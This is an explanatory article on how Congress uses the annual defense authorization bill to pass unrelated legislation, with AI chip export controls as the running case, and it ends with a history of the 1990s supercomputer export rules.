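# Defense authorization bills as vehicles for AI chip export legislation

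## The annual defense bill and United States export controls on AI chips

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law in which the United States Congress sets military policy and authorizes military spending. Congress has enacted one for every fiscal year since 1962. Because most people in Washington expect the next one to pass too, members of Congress use it to carry legislation on other subjects, recently including limits on exports of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that three chip bills needed to be included in the defense bill for fiscal 2027, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defense bill had not passed by 4 December.

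### Authorizing and appropriating

Congress normally funds the government in two steps. An authorization act sets up or continues a program and states how much Congress may give it. An appropriations act then provides the money. The full title of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), or NDAA, begins "An Act To authorize appropriations". The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), provides that "the following sums are appropriated" and lists them, starting with $56,052,343,000 for Army personnel. The Pentagon needs an appropriations act to draw on the Treasury, since the NDAA does not give it that power, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains.

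Authorization and appropriation can be months apart. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 NDAA on 18 December 2025. *Will the Government Shut Down This Month?*, published by the military officers' association MOAA in January 2026, noted that Congress had still not approved that year's defense appropriations. Most of the government was running on a continuing resolution, a law that provides temporary funding.

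A federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. Negotiators try to finish each NDAA before 1 October because many of the powers in the previous act expire with the fiscal year. They often miss this deadline, as with the fiscal 2026 act, which was eleven weeks late.

The House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the annual defense bill. Export controls normally fall to the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs Committees, which is why Scott had a say over the chip bills.

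The annual defense bill began as an attempt by one of these committees to gain power. In the 1950s the Senate Armed Services Committee held hearings that revealed duplication and waste in weapons programs, and its members realized that the appropriations committees and the executive branch were making most of the decisions. According to Chuzi (2020), in *Defense Lawmaking*, the committee's chairman, Richard Russell, responded by writing into a 1959 military construction bill a requirement that Congress authorize planes, missiles and ships before appropriating money for them. The first annual defense authorization followed in 1961. Wilson (2025), in *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, counts the fiscal 2026 act as the 65th in a row.

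### How far "must-pass" is true

Agencies close if Congress fails to pass appropriations, but failing to pass an authorization has less drastic effects. The Constitution does not require authorization before appropriation, and outside defense Congress often skips it. For fiscal 2020, Congress appropriated $332 billion for programs whose authorizations had expired, according to Congressional Budget Office estimates that Chuzi cites. As of 2020, Congress had not passed a full authorization for the State Department since 2002, and the department stayed open. The Pentagon could also do much of its work with appropriations alone. When Congress had passed the NDAA every year for 52 years, Defense Daily's *Force-shaping Special Pays, Bonuses to Expire Dec. 31* called that record a point of pride for Congress with "little practical impact" on the Pentagon.

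Some things would stop without the bill. The clearest list dates from December 2020, when Trump threatened to veto the fiscal 2021 bill. The Pentagon may not spend money on new military construction until Congress authorizes the projects, and Tiron's *Trump Defense Veto Puts Munition Security, Health Funds at Risk* put the projects at stake that year at almost $6 billion. Authority for military bonuses, hazard pay and certain benefits for civilians in combat zones was due to expire on 31 December. Federal News Network also listed incentive pay for nuclear officers, income replacement for reservists whom the military mobilizes often, and $20,000 bonuses for nurse officer candidates. Basic pay would have continued, but a formula in existing law would have replaced the planned 3 percent raise. Trump vetoed the bill, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

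These are real losses for the people concerned, but Congress could prevent most of them with a bill of a few pages. The full NDAA is hard to abandon for political reasons. Mac Thornberry, then the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told Tiron that nearly 200 House members were directly responsible for at least one provision in the 2020 bill. Members put their provisions in the NDAA because it always passes, and their stake in those provisions is part of the reason it does. Another Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2025), on the bill's structure, says that other committees' legislation is so often included in the NDAA partly because the bill is consistently enacted.

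The expectation that Congress will pass the annual defense bill came under unusual strain in 2026. On 30 June the House voted down the rule for debating its version of the fiscal 2027 bill, 198 to 224. Two weeks later Senate Democrats, who objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's cost, blocked debate on the Senate version. MeriTalk reported that the vote was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes normally needed to end a filibuster. The House passed its bill on 22 July by only 216 to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). A close first vote does not by itself mean that the bill will fail. The House had passed its fiscal 2026 version by 231 to 196, according to Bloomberg Government's *Must-Pass Defense Policy Bill in Flux in Congress* (2025), and the final compromise then passed by 312 to 112. But Senate Democrats had blocked the fiscal 2027 bill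 partly over the war, which was still dividing Congress in December.

By early December, some key lawmakers were worried that the NDAA might fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining it with a stopgap funding measure, ahead of a shutdown deadline on 11 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported Thune as saying that a text might appear that weekend and that the defense bill could pass "if we have a legislative vehicle for it to ride on", meaning another bill that would carry it into law. The NDAA usually carries other legislation in this way, but this time it needed a vehicle itself. The candidate was a funding bill, which is much closer to being literally "must-pass".

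### Licenses, thresholds and Nvidia's chips

An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most goods don't need one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides which civilian goods with military uses need a license, rules on applications and enforces the controls. Its standing authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The controls still apply after an item leaves the United States, so a company in Singapore that wants to send a controlled American chip to another country may also need a license.

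A "ban" on selling chips to China usually means a license requirement combined with a policy of refusing applications. The government can therefore reopen the market by approving applications, without taking any chip off the control list.

Whether an exporter needs a license for an AI chip depends on the destination, the user and the chip's processing power. BIS measures that power as total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. Since October 2023, data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have fallen under the strictest category of control. Weaker chips can also be controlled if their performance is high for their silicon area. Without that test, a buyer could assemble the same computing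 power from a larger number of small chips.

Chipmakers can also design chips to stay under the thresholds. After the October 2023 rules, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, produced the H20 for Chinese customers, with a TPP just under 2,400. The H200, which belongs to the same Hopper generation, has a TPP of about 16,000, more than six times as high. The gap in usefulness is smaller, because TPP doesn't measure memory, and the H20 has fast memory, which matters a good deal for running a finished model. Blackwell is the next generation after Hopper, and Eastland notes that Nvidia is now selling a still newer one, Vera Rubin. In early December 2026, the dispute in Washington over direct sales was mainly about which of these chips to allow. Trump had allowed H200 sales to China but repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell and Vera Rubin from Chinese buyers.

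### Executive chip policy, 2022 to 2026

The modern controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to advanced chips and the means of making them. BIS reinforced the rules on 17 October 2023. BIS said both rounds were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage".

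BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have sorted the world into tiers for chip licensing and controlled the export of certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but the formal repeal took another eighteen months, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

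The United States government reversed its policy on the H20 more quickly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a license to sell the chip to China, which stopped the sales. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales.

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent, according to licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs chairman released in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,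 2026) adds that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

The 2023 rules stopped exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power, so Chinese companies rented it instead. Data centers multiplied in Malaysia and neighboring countries to meet that demand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

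In mid-November 2026 BIS released a rule against this practice, and it took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centers count together, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by dividing the computing power among them. Operators can also need authorization for chips they already have if they start renting them to such customers above the threshold. Those who were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days to get a license.

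Lawyers doubt that the rule has a firm legal basis. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover selling computing power as a service, since the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new statutory authority. BIS now says that the 2023 rules covered such rentals all along.

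The executive branch took all of these steps without needing a vote in Congress. It announced a worldwide licensing system and dropped it four months later, stopped H20 sales and let them resume within the same year, and then opened the Chinese market to a far stronger chip. A future administration could undo the data-center rule just as easily. Members of Congress who want the limits to last therefore have a reason to write them into a statute, which requires a bill that will pass.

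### Chips abroad and developers at home

Export controls limit who may obtain American technology abroad, while frontier AI oversight means placing legal duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, wherever their customers are. These duties could include assessing a model's dangers before release, submitting to audits, reporting safety incidents and obeying emergency orders.

In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The new version would also override state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan might go ahead without the bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

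The chip bills could be attached to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Frontier AI oversight has had no comparable route, perhaps because no annual bill is a natural fit for rules on AI developers. But Trahan and Obernolte had not yet agreed on the text of their own bill, and if Congress as a whole is similarly divided over what developers should have to do, having an annual bill to attach the rules to would not be enough to pass them.

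## How an unrelated bill is attached to the defense bill, and how it is removed

Suppose a member of Congress writes a one-page bill requiring BIS to refuse licenses for AI chips above a certain performance level if the buyer is in China. On its own, the bill would go to House Foreign Affairs or Senate Banking and probably stay there. Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress, and about 300 become law, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. The sponsor has a better chance of getting the same text into the NDAA than of passing it alone.

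Appropriations bills are even harder to vote down than the NDAA, but House and Senate rules forbid putting new legislation in them, though Chuzi notes that Congress often does it anyway. Authorization bills have no such restriction because their purpose is to make policy. The NDAA also now includes policy that used to go in other authorization bills, which Congress stopped passing. As of 2020, for example, Congress had not passed a stand-alone foreign aid authorization since 1985, and much of that policy had moved into the defense bill.

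The export page can enter the NDAA at several stages, and different people can stop it at each one.

| Stage | Who can add the page | Who can stop it | Recorded vote on the page itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Armed Services text | The chairman, or members by amendment | The chairman, a committee majority, or the Foreign Affairs chairman | Only if members ask for one |
| Senate Armed Services text | The chairman, or members by amendment | The chairman or a committee majority | Sometimes, usually in closed session |
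| House floor | A majority, if the Rules Committee allows the amendment | The Rules Committee or a majority | Often none |
| Senate floor | The bill's managers, or a senator who gets a vote | One senator, if adoption needs unanimous consent; 41 senators, if it needs cloture | Usually none in a manager's amendment |
| Conference | Armed Services and party leaders | The same leaders, and those of the committees of jurisdiction | None |
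| Final passage | Nobody | A House majority, or 41 senators | One vote in each chamber on the whole bill |
| President | Nobody | The president, unless two-thirds of each chamber override | Only on the whole bill, after a veto |

### Committee text

The chairman and subcommittee chairs of the House Armed Services Committee write the first draft of the defense bill, called the "mark". The committee then amends it in a meeting called a markup. The sponsor of a chip export bill can ask the chairman to include its text in the mark, or a committee member can offer the text as an amendment. In both cases, the committee typically requires a letter from the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, according to the Congressional Research Service. The letter waives Foreign Affairs' right to ask for its own turn at the defense bill, a "sequential referral" that could delay it.

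Thornberry, who chaired the committee from 2015 to 2019, describes the letter requirement in *The National Defense Authorization Act* (2021) as a tradition that members renew by unanimous consent at the start of each markup. The committee's report on the bill typically includes the letters, so anyone can see which chairmen stood aside.

A provision can get through committee markup with very little discussion. Members submitted 335 amendments for the fiscal 2016 markup and 420 for fiscal 2019. Staff work out the wording of most amendments in advance, and the committee accepts these with little debate. It debates 40 or 50 and takes a roll-call vote on about half of those. The Senate Armed Services Committee generally holds its markup behind closed doors.

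### The House floor

Any House member can file a floor amendment, including one that the Armed Services Committee could not consider because it fell under another committee's jurisdiction. The Rules Committee, which the majority party's leaders control, then decides which amendments the House may debate. By Thornberry's count, it allowed 135 of the 355 amendments filed to the fiscal 2016 bill and 407 of the 752 filed to the fiscal 2021 bill. For fiscal 2021, 46 percent of the permitted amendments had only Democratic sponsors, 11 percent had only Republican sponsors, and 43 percent had sponsors from both parties. Democrats held the majority and had filed more amendments, but Thornberry notes that earlier Republican majorities had divided the permitted amendments more evenly between the parties.

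The House's germaneness rule requires an amendment to deal with the same subject as the text it would change. The export page might fail that test, because a licensing rule for commercial chips has little to do with authorizing military programs. But the Rules Committee can write a waiver into the special rule, the resolution that sets the terms of debate, and the House adopts that resolution by simple majority. Germaneness is therefore mainly an obstacle to amendments that the majority's leaders do not want. Roll Call (2022) reported that the House added dozens of seemingly unrelated amendments to its fiscal 2023 bill, including provisions on crack cocaine, rabies, free tampons and the Grand Canyon.

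Few of these amendments get their own vote. The House combines uncontroversial ones into large groups, approves each group "en bloc", and usually holds ten to twenty recorded votes on the rest. It doesn't vote on amendments that the Rules Committee leaves out, which in 2025 included a House amendment containing the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers first claim on AI chips.

Leaders can also use the special rule to attach a bill. The rule that the House defeated in June 2026 would have attached the SAVE America Act, which includes voter identification requirements, to the defense bill after it passed the House. Thirteen Republicans voted against the rule because they wanted a firmer link between the two bills, MeriTalk reported. Because Democrats also opposed the rule, those thirteen votes were enough to stop the defense bill and the 312 amendments waiting to be added to it.

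### The Senate floor

The Senate has no general germaneness rule, so a senator can file an export bill as an amendment to almost any other bill, though filing does not guarantee a vote. In 2025 Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, filed the Remote Access Security Act as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 NDAA, according to Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* (2025). The amendment would have closed a gap in the Export Control Reform Act by extending it to remote use of controlled items. BIS tried to close the same gap by regulation in November 2026.

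The easiest way to attach an unrelated bill is through the manager's amendment. The chairman and senior minority member of the Armed Services Committee, who manage the defense bill, collect proposals that both parties accept and ask the Senate to adopt them together by unanimous consent. One objection blocks that request, so the managers check each item with the senators most likely to object, starting with the leaders of the committee that normally handles the subject. A single senator can often get an item removed by telling the managers that he will object.

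Without unanimous consent, the bill's supporters need cloture, a vote of 60 senators to limit debate. Once the Senate has voted for cloture on the bill, amendments that are not germane are out of order. A senator who has filed an export amendment but hasn't yet secured a vote on it can then lose the chance.

### Conference and the missing vote

Both chambers must pass the same text before the bill goes to the president. If only the House has passed the export provision, negotiators must decide whether the Senate will accept it, and they can drop it without a vote. Each chamber then votes on a compromise that lacks the provision, and neither can amend the bill. A representative who voted for the provision in July and wants it back in December can only vote against the whole defense bill.

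Negotiators removed a repeal of the 2002 authorization for war in Iraq that the House had included in its fiscal 2020 bill. The final fiscal 2026 bill left out a measure by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Tim Sheehy to let the military repair its own equipment, although the defense secretary had originally supported it. Warren told The Washington Times (2025) that industry lobbyists had "managed to get to someone behind closed doors". Outsiders have trouble checking an account like hers. The statement that accompanies the final text has a section titled "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted", as the Congressional Research Service explains, but the statement typically doesn't name the people who objected.

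In a formal conference, each chamber appoints negotiators, called conferees. Under limits on "scope", they may settle the differences between the two versions but may not add a subject that neither chamber has passed. If the House bill bars chips above one performance level and the Senate bill sets a higher level, the conferees can choose one in between, but they cannot add a restriction on chipmaking machines if neither bill mentions them. The House can waive the scope limits by majority vote. In the Senate, any member can raise a point of order against the new material, and setting the objection aside takes 60 votes.

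In recent years, negotiators have often avoided these limits by skipping the formal conference. The leaders of the two Armed Services Committees agree on a text, and the House adopts it as an amendment to another bill that has already moved between the chambers. Because there is no conference report, the scope rules don't apply. The House waives its germaneness rule when it takes up the text, and the Senate majority leader can fill the available amendment slots so that nobody else can offer one.

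For fiscal 2023, the House put the agreed text of the defense bill into H.R. 7776. The official title of U.S. Congress' *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022) still described an act for improving "the rivers and harbors of the United States". The fiscal 2025 act was a House amendment to a Senate amendment to another bill, H.R. 5009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025).

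The informal method also lets negotiations start before the Senate has passed its version. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill that the full House had passed with one that only the Senate committee had approved. This method can help or hurt the sponsor of an export provision, because negotiators can quietly add the provision to the final text even if it was in neither version, and can remove it just as quietly.

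### Clearance and the party leaders

Before the Armed Services leaders add a provision on another committee's subject to the final text, they normally ask that committee's leaders to agree, a step called clearance. It resembles the waiver letter in the House markup, but it comes much later, covers both chambers and usually leaves no public document. Eastland learned of Scott's clearance for the three chip bills from people who spoke anonymously.

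Clearance is a custom, and the Armed Services leaders have practical reasons to follow it. They need votes from members of the other committees, and they don't want those committees writing defense policy into their own bills. The custom gives the chairman of another committee a good deal of power over a provision he dislikes, because he can refuse clearance without holding a hearing, and the provision's supporters may have no chance to outvote him.

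Party leaders can overrule a chairman or block a provision he has cleared. The Speaker and the Senate majority leader decide when the final text comes to a vote, and they can refuse to schedule it until a provision is removed. According to the Niskanen Center, a think tank, party and committee leaders are typically the main negotiators over the contents of any large package. They also trade provisions. In December 2019, paid parental leave for federal employees went into the final defense bill as part of a deal that also created the Space Force, which President Trump wanted.

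While each chamber debates its defense bill, the administration sends Congress a list of objections. The list for the House's fiscal 2021 bill covered nearly sixty issues in thirteen pages, in language ranging from "urges" to "strongly object". Thornberry writes that the negotiators then have to judge which items would lead to a veto. According to Eastland, the administration typically lobbies for its last changes while Congress reconciles the two versions.

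### Provisions that cost money

Most spending in the NDAA is discretionary, so Congress still has to appropriate it. But some provisions create mandatory spending. A provision that gives every retired soldier a larger pension, for example, requires the government to pay every year without a new decision by Congress.

Such a provision needs an offset, a saving of equal size elsewhere. The House Armed Services Committee often asks for one when an amendment would raise spending. This is fairly easy for a discretionary program, because the sponsor can take the money from another line in the bill's funding tables. The sponsor can't offset a pension increase this way, because the tables only authorize money that Congress has yet to provide. The sponsor has to find a cut in another mandatory program or a new source of revenue, which often belongs to yet another committee whose leaders must agree.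 If there is no offset, a member can raise a point of order under the budget rules. The House can waive it by majority vote, but the Senate generally needs 60 votes.

The one-page export provision largely avoids this problem. It regulates companies without paying anyone, and its main direct cost to the government is the salaries of licensing officers, which Congress funds through annual appropriations. If the sponsor added a fund that automatically compensated chipmakers for lost sales, the provision would need an offset too.

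### The president's choice

The president has to accept or reject the final bill as a whole. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argued that Trump "is going to have to sign" the defense bill whatever else is in it, because he wants more defense spending and money for the war with Iran.

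On 23 December 2020, Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He also objected to its plan to rename military bases that honored Confederate officers and to its limits on withdrawing troops from abroad. The House overrode the veto by 322 to 87 on 28 December and the Senate by 81 to 13 on 1 January, so the bill became law with the provisions he opposed and without the repeal.

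The 2020 override was an exception. Presidents had vetoed the annual defense bill five times before, most recently in 2015, and Thornberry writes that each time Congress quickly revised the bill and the president signed it. In 2020, after Trump had lost the election, more than two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

A rider is therefore safe from a veto only if the whole bill has two-thirds support. The House passed the final fiscal 2026 bill with 29 votes more than two-thirds, but its version of the fiscal 2027 bill fell far short. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then has to start again. If the NDAA reaches Trump in the last days of December and Congress adjourns before his ten days to decide are over, he may be able to block it by not signing it. Combining it with a stopgap funding bill, as Thune was considering on 3 December,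 would make a veto more damaging, since agencies could close as well.

West's claim is more plausible for a single provision. A president is unlikely to veto a trillion-dollar defense bill over one page on chip exports. He is much more likely to have that page removed before the bill reaches him, when his staff can press a chairman or the Speaker in private.

### How many bills become law inside other bills

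Official counts of enacted bills credit only the sponsor of the bill that the president signs. If Congress copied a chip export bill into the NDAA, the records would show that the sponsor's bill died in committee. Political scientists have tried to correct this by comparing the texts of bills to find copied language.

*Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) applied the method to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It compared each section of the law with each section of every failed bill from the same Congress and found hundreds of connections. Some were to Republican bills, although no Republican voted for the law. The law was passed using a bill that began as seven pages on mortgage help for service members.

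Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, extended the search to two decades of lawmaking and looked for whole bills that had become law inside others, which they call "hitchhikers". About half of the bills that became law did so this way. The true share is probably higher, because the study counted only complete bills, and only when both texts came from the same Congress. Counting hitchhikers doubled the number of members with at least one bill that became law, and the additional members were more often from the minority party and less often leaders. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own, partly because the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House.

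Eatough and Preece (2024), in *Crediting Invisible Work*, looked for smaller pieces. They took 911,711 sections from House bills of 1989 to 2015 and compared them using the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the amount of text that two sections share by the total amount of different text in both:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two sections contain 100 different words or phrases between them and share 60, the score is 0.6. Eatough and Preece treated anything above 0.35 as a probable match and also searched later Congresses, since members often reintroduce old ideas. They found 17,013 cases in which text from a failed bill appeared in another member's bill. Per two-year Congress, House members had an average of 0.4 of their own bills become law and got text into an average of 0.24 laws sponsored by other members.

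The method ignores word order, so it can match two sections that use similar words but have different effects. A match also doesn't prove that one member copied from another, since both may have used a draft from the same agency or lobbying group. Even so, the basic finding led the Center for Effective Lawmaking, which scores every member of Congress, to give members credit for their text in other members' laws, starting with the Congress that opened in 2021.

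These figures cover all laws, so they do not show the NDAA's share. The House allowed three times as many floor amendments to the NDAA for fiscal 2021 as for fiscal 2016, which suggests that its share has grown. Thornberry writes that unrelated subjects were rare in the bill a few years earlier, but that by 2021 Congress was adding "entire bills" to it.

### Whether riders escape scrutiny

Opponents of riders say that Congress uses the defense bill to pass measures that could not pass on their own. Their best-known example is from December 2014, when the fiscal 2015 NDAA traded federal land in Arizona that Apache people hold sacred to a mining company for other land. POGO, a watchdog group, wrote that Senators John McCain and Jeff Flake had sneaked the exchange "under the radar" on a bill that had to pass. Conservatives attacked the same part of the bill for different reasons. The Heritage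 Foundation's *Behold* criticized its new parks and wilderness areas and argued that even the worthwhile items did not belong in a defense bill.

The usual defense of riders is that many have already been through the committees that know the subject. Taylor, Quiñones and Snider (2014) reported in *Wilderness, Parks, Energy Bills Hitch Ride on Defense Authorization* that the leaders of the Senate Energy and House Natural Resources Committees had negotiated the 2014 package of dozens of bills. Casas and his co-authors suggest in their LegBranch article that riders also attract less attention, so members are probably more likely to judge them on their merits than on which party gains. The article does not test this explanation.

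The reply is only partly convincing for the 2014 package. A deal between committee leaders is not a committee vote, and the lawmakers who attached the lands bills hoped to pass the whole defense bill within about a week. Other members had little time to find the Arizona exchange and no way to vote against it alone. The reply is much more convincing for a bill that a committee has debated, amended and approved in public before its leaders clear it for the NDAA. Members would know who supported the one-page export provision and what its critics had said if it had gone through House Foreign Affairs first, but not if someone wrote it during the final negotiations.

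Riders can also shift power between departments. A former official of both the State and Defense Departments told Chuzi that Armed Services staff begin their drafts with "the Secretary of Defense shall", even on foreign assistance. The State Department then asks for changes, but it often gives way because no other bill is likely to pass. An export provision similarly risks shifting power from the Commerce Department, which runs the licensing system, to the Pentagon, which is overseen by the committees that write the NDAA.

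Too many riders can endanger the defense bill. When the House passed its fiscal 2021 version in July 2020, 81 Republicans voted against it, and Thornberry attributes much of that opposition to unrelated additions, including several on public lands in the West.

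## Export limits that Congress wrote into defense bills in the 1990s

Congress used the defense bills for fiscal 1998 and 1999 to set export rules that the Clinton administration would have preferred to set itself. The first limited exports of powerful computers and let the president raise the performance level at which the limits applied. The second put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons and did not let the president move them back. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the satellite rule, cited it in 2026 as a reason to keep the three chip bills out of the fiscal 2027 NDAA.

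### The computer rule

Clinton had loosened export controls on computers in a policy that took effect in January 1996. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the policy sorted countries into four tiers. Countries in tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, could buy any computer, and the seven in tier 4, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost none. Tier 2 had a high limit. Tier 3 contained 50 countries that worried officials for military or proliferation reasons, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel.

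The government measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For tier 3, a military buyer's computer needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS and a civilian buyer's above 7,000. Between those levels, exporters decided for themselves whether a customer was civilian. (An H200 performs about a million times as many operations per second as a 2,000-MTOPS computer, though on shorter numbers.)

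Exporters' judgment soon proved unreliable. GAO (1998) reported that 17 computers had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Another turned up at a Chinese military research institute. In April 1997 the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, urged a House subcommittee to require a license for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS going to tier 3. The group's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* reports that the House approved an amendment to that effect and the Senate rejected it, both by large margins, and that the conference settled on a weaker version. Vice President Al Gore lobbied against it. Clinton had twice threatened a veto, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997), but signed the bill on 18 November 1997.

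Sections 1211 to 1215 of the act, Public Law 105-85, required an exporter to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce had 24 hours to forward the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of the five agencies objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a license. Commerce also had to check each computer after shipment.

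The president could raise the 2,000 threshold without a vote in Congress, but only 180 days after sending a report to four committees. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply such computers, what military uses they would have and how those uses would affect American security. The administration had wanted a wait of 30 to 60 days. Removing a country from tier 3 took 120 days, and the act barred the president from removing China, Russia, India, Israel or Pakistan.

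### One sale under the rule

In March 1998, an American company that wanted to sell a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a telecommunications company in China had to file a notice and wait ten days. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency might well have objected to such a sale, since its officials believed that Chinese telecommunications companies had close ties to the military. A year earlier, the American company could have concluded that the buyer was civilian and shipped the computer without a license.

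Under the procedure in the Federal Register (1998), Commerce turned the notice into a license application after an objection. It could then ask for more information, such as who would have remote access to the computer. If the exporter did not answer within 30 days, Commerce returned the application "without action", which blocked the sale. An approval came with conditions, including a ban on resale without permission. Later, an American official was supposed to visit the computer, record its serial number and find out who was using it.

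The company would have needed a license from the start for a computer rated at 8,000 MTOPS, but it could have shipped one rated at 1,900 without giving notice. Some exporters did replace their original order with a computer just under the threshold.

GAO counted 938 notices between 3 February 1998 and 19 March 1999, or about 16 a week. In April 1997 William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had testified that companies were exporting about two computers a week of the kind the rule would cover. The agencies let 828 of the proposed sales go ahead and objected to 101, while the other nine notices were incomplete. The 101 contested sales became license applications, of which Commerce approved 16, refused 6 and returned 79.

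The rule held up about one proposed sale in nine, and some of those would have failed anyway because the customer canceled. Nine objections concerned buyers who had earlier received American computers without a license. This suggests the review caught customers whom exporters had misjudged, but four of those objections involved buyers in India and were due to new sanctions after the nuclear tests of May 1998.

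Checking computers after shipment proved harder. Exporters sent 390 computers above the threshold to tier 3 countries in the first year, and Commerce completed checks on 104. Of the other 286, 187 were in China, which did not allow visits to check them before June 1998. All 104 completed checks were favorable, but one unfinished check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

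### How ordinary computers overtook the threshold

Two days after Clinton signed the act, Reinsch told the Wisconsin Project, "The absurdity of this provision will become obvious within a short period of time." By August 2000, the fastest single mass-market processor ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) of the Congressional Research Service. Under the original threshold, Commerce would have had to review sales of ordinary office computers to China and then inspect the computers in person.

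Clinton and his successor, George W. Bush, raised the threshold five times.

| Report to Congress | New threshold (MTOPS) | In force |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 | Early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
| December 2001 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

The waiting period made the rule lag behind the market. In July 1999 the administration judged that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were too widely available to control, but exporters still had to give notice of any sale above 2,000 MTOPS for another six months (Federal Register, 1999). On 1 February 2000, the administration announced both that it would enforce the 6,500 threshold and that the threshold would increase to 12,500.

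Congress itself amended the rules in later defense bills. The original act had kept the threshold for checks after shipment at 2,000 MTOPS even if the president raised the threshold for notices, so the fiscal 2000 act tied the two together. The fiscal 2001 act cut the wait from 180 days to 60. In March 2001 the notice threshold rose to 85,000 MTOPS, the level above which tier 3 sales needed a license anyway. After that, no sales fell under the notice procedure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006).

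As he left office, Clinton recommended that Congress repeal the computer provisions. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against an amendment to the next defense bill that would have repealed them. The provisions still appear in the U.S. Code with the figure of 2,000 MTOPS, and in July 2026 the *High performance computers* section of the Code of Federal Regulations still required exporters to report certain shipments bound for tier 3 countries.

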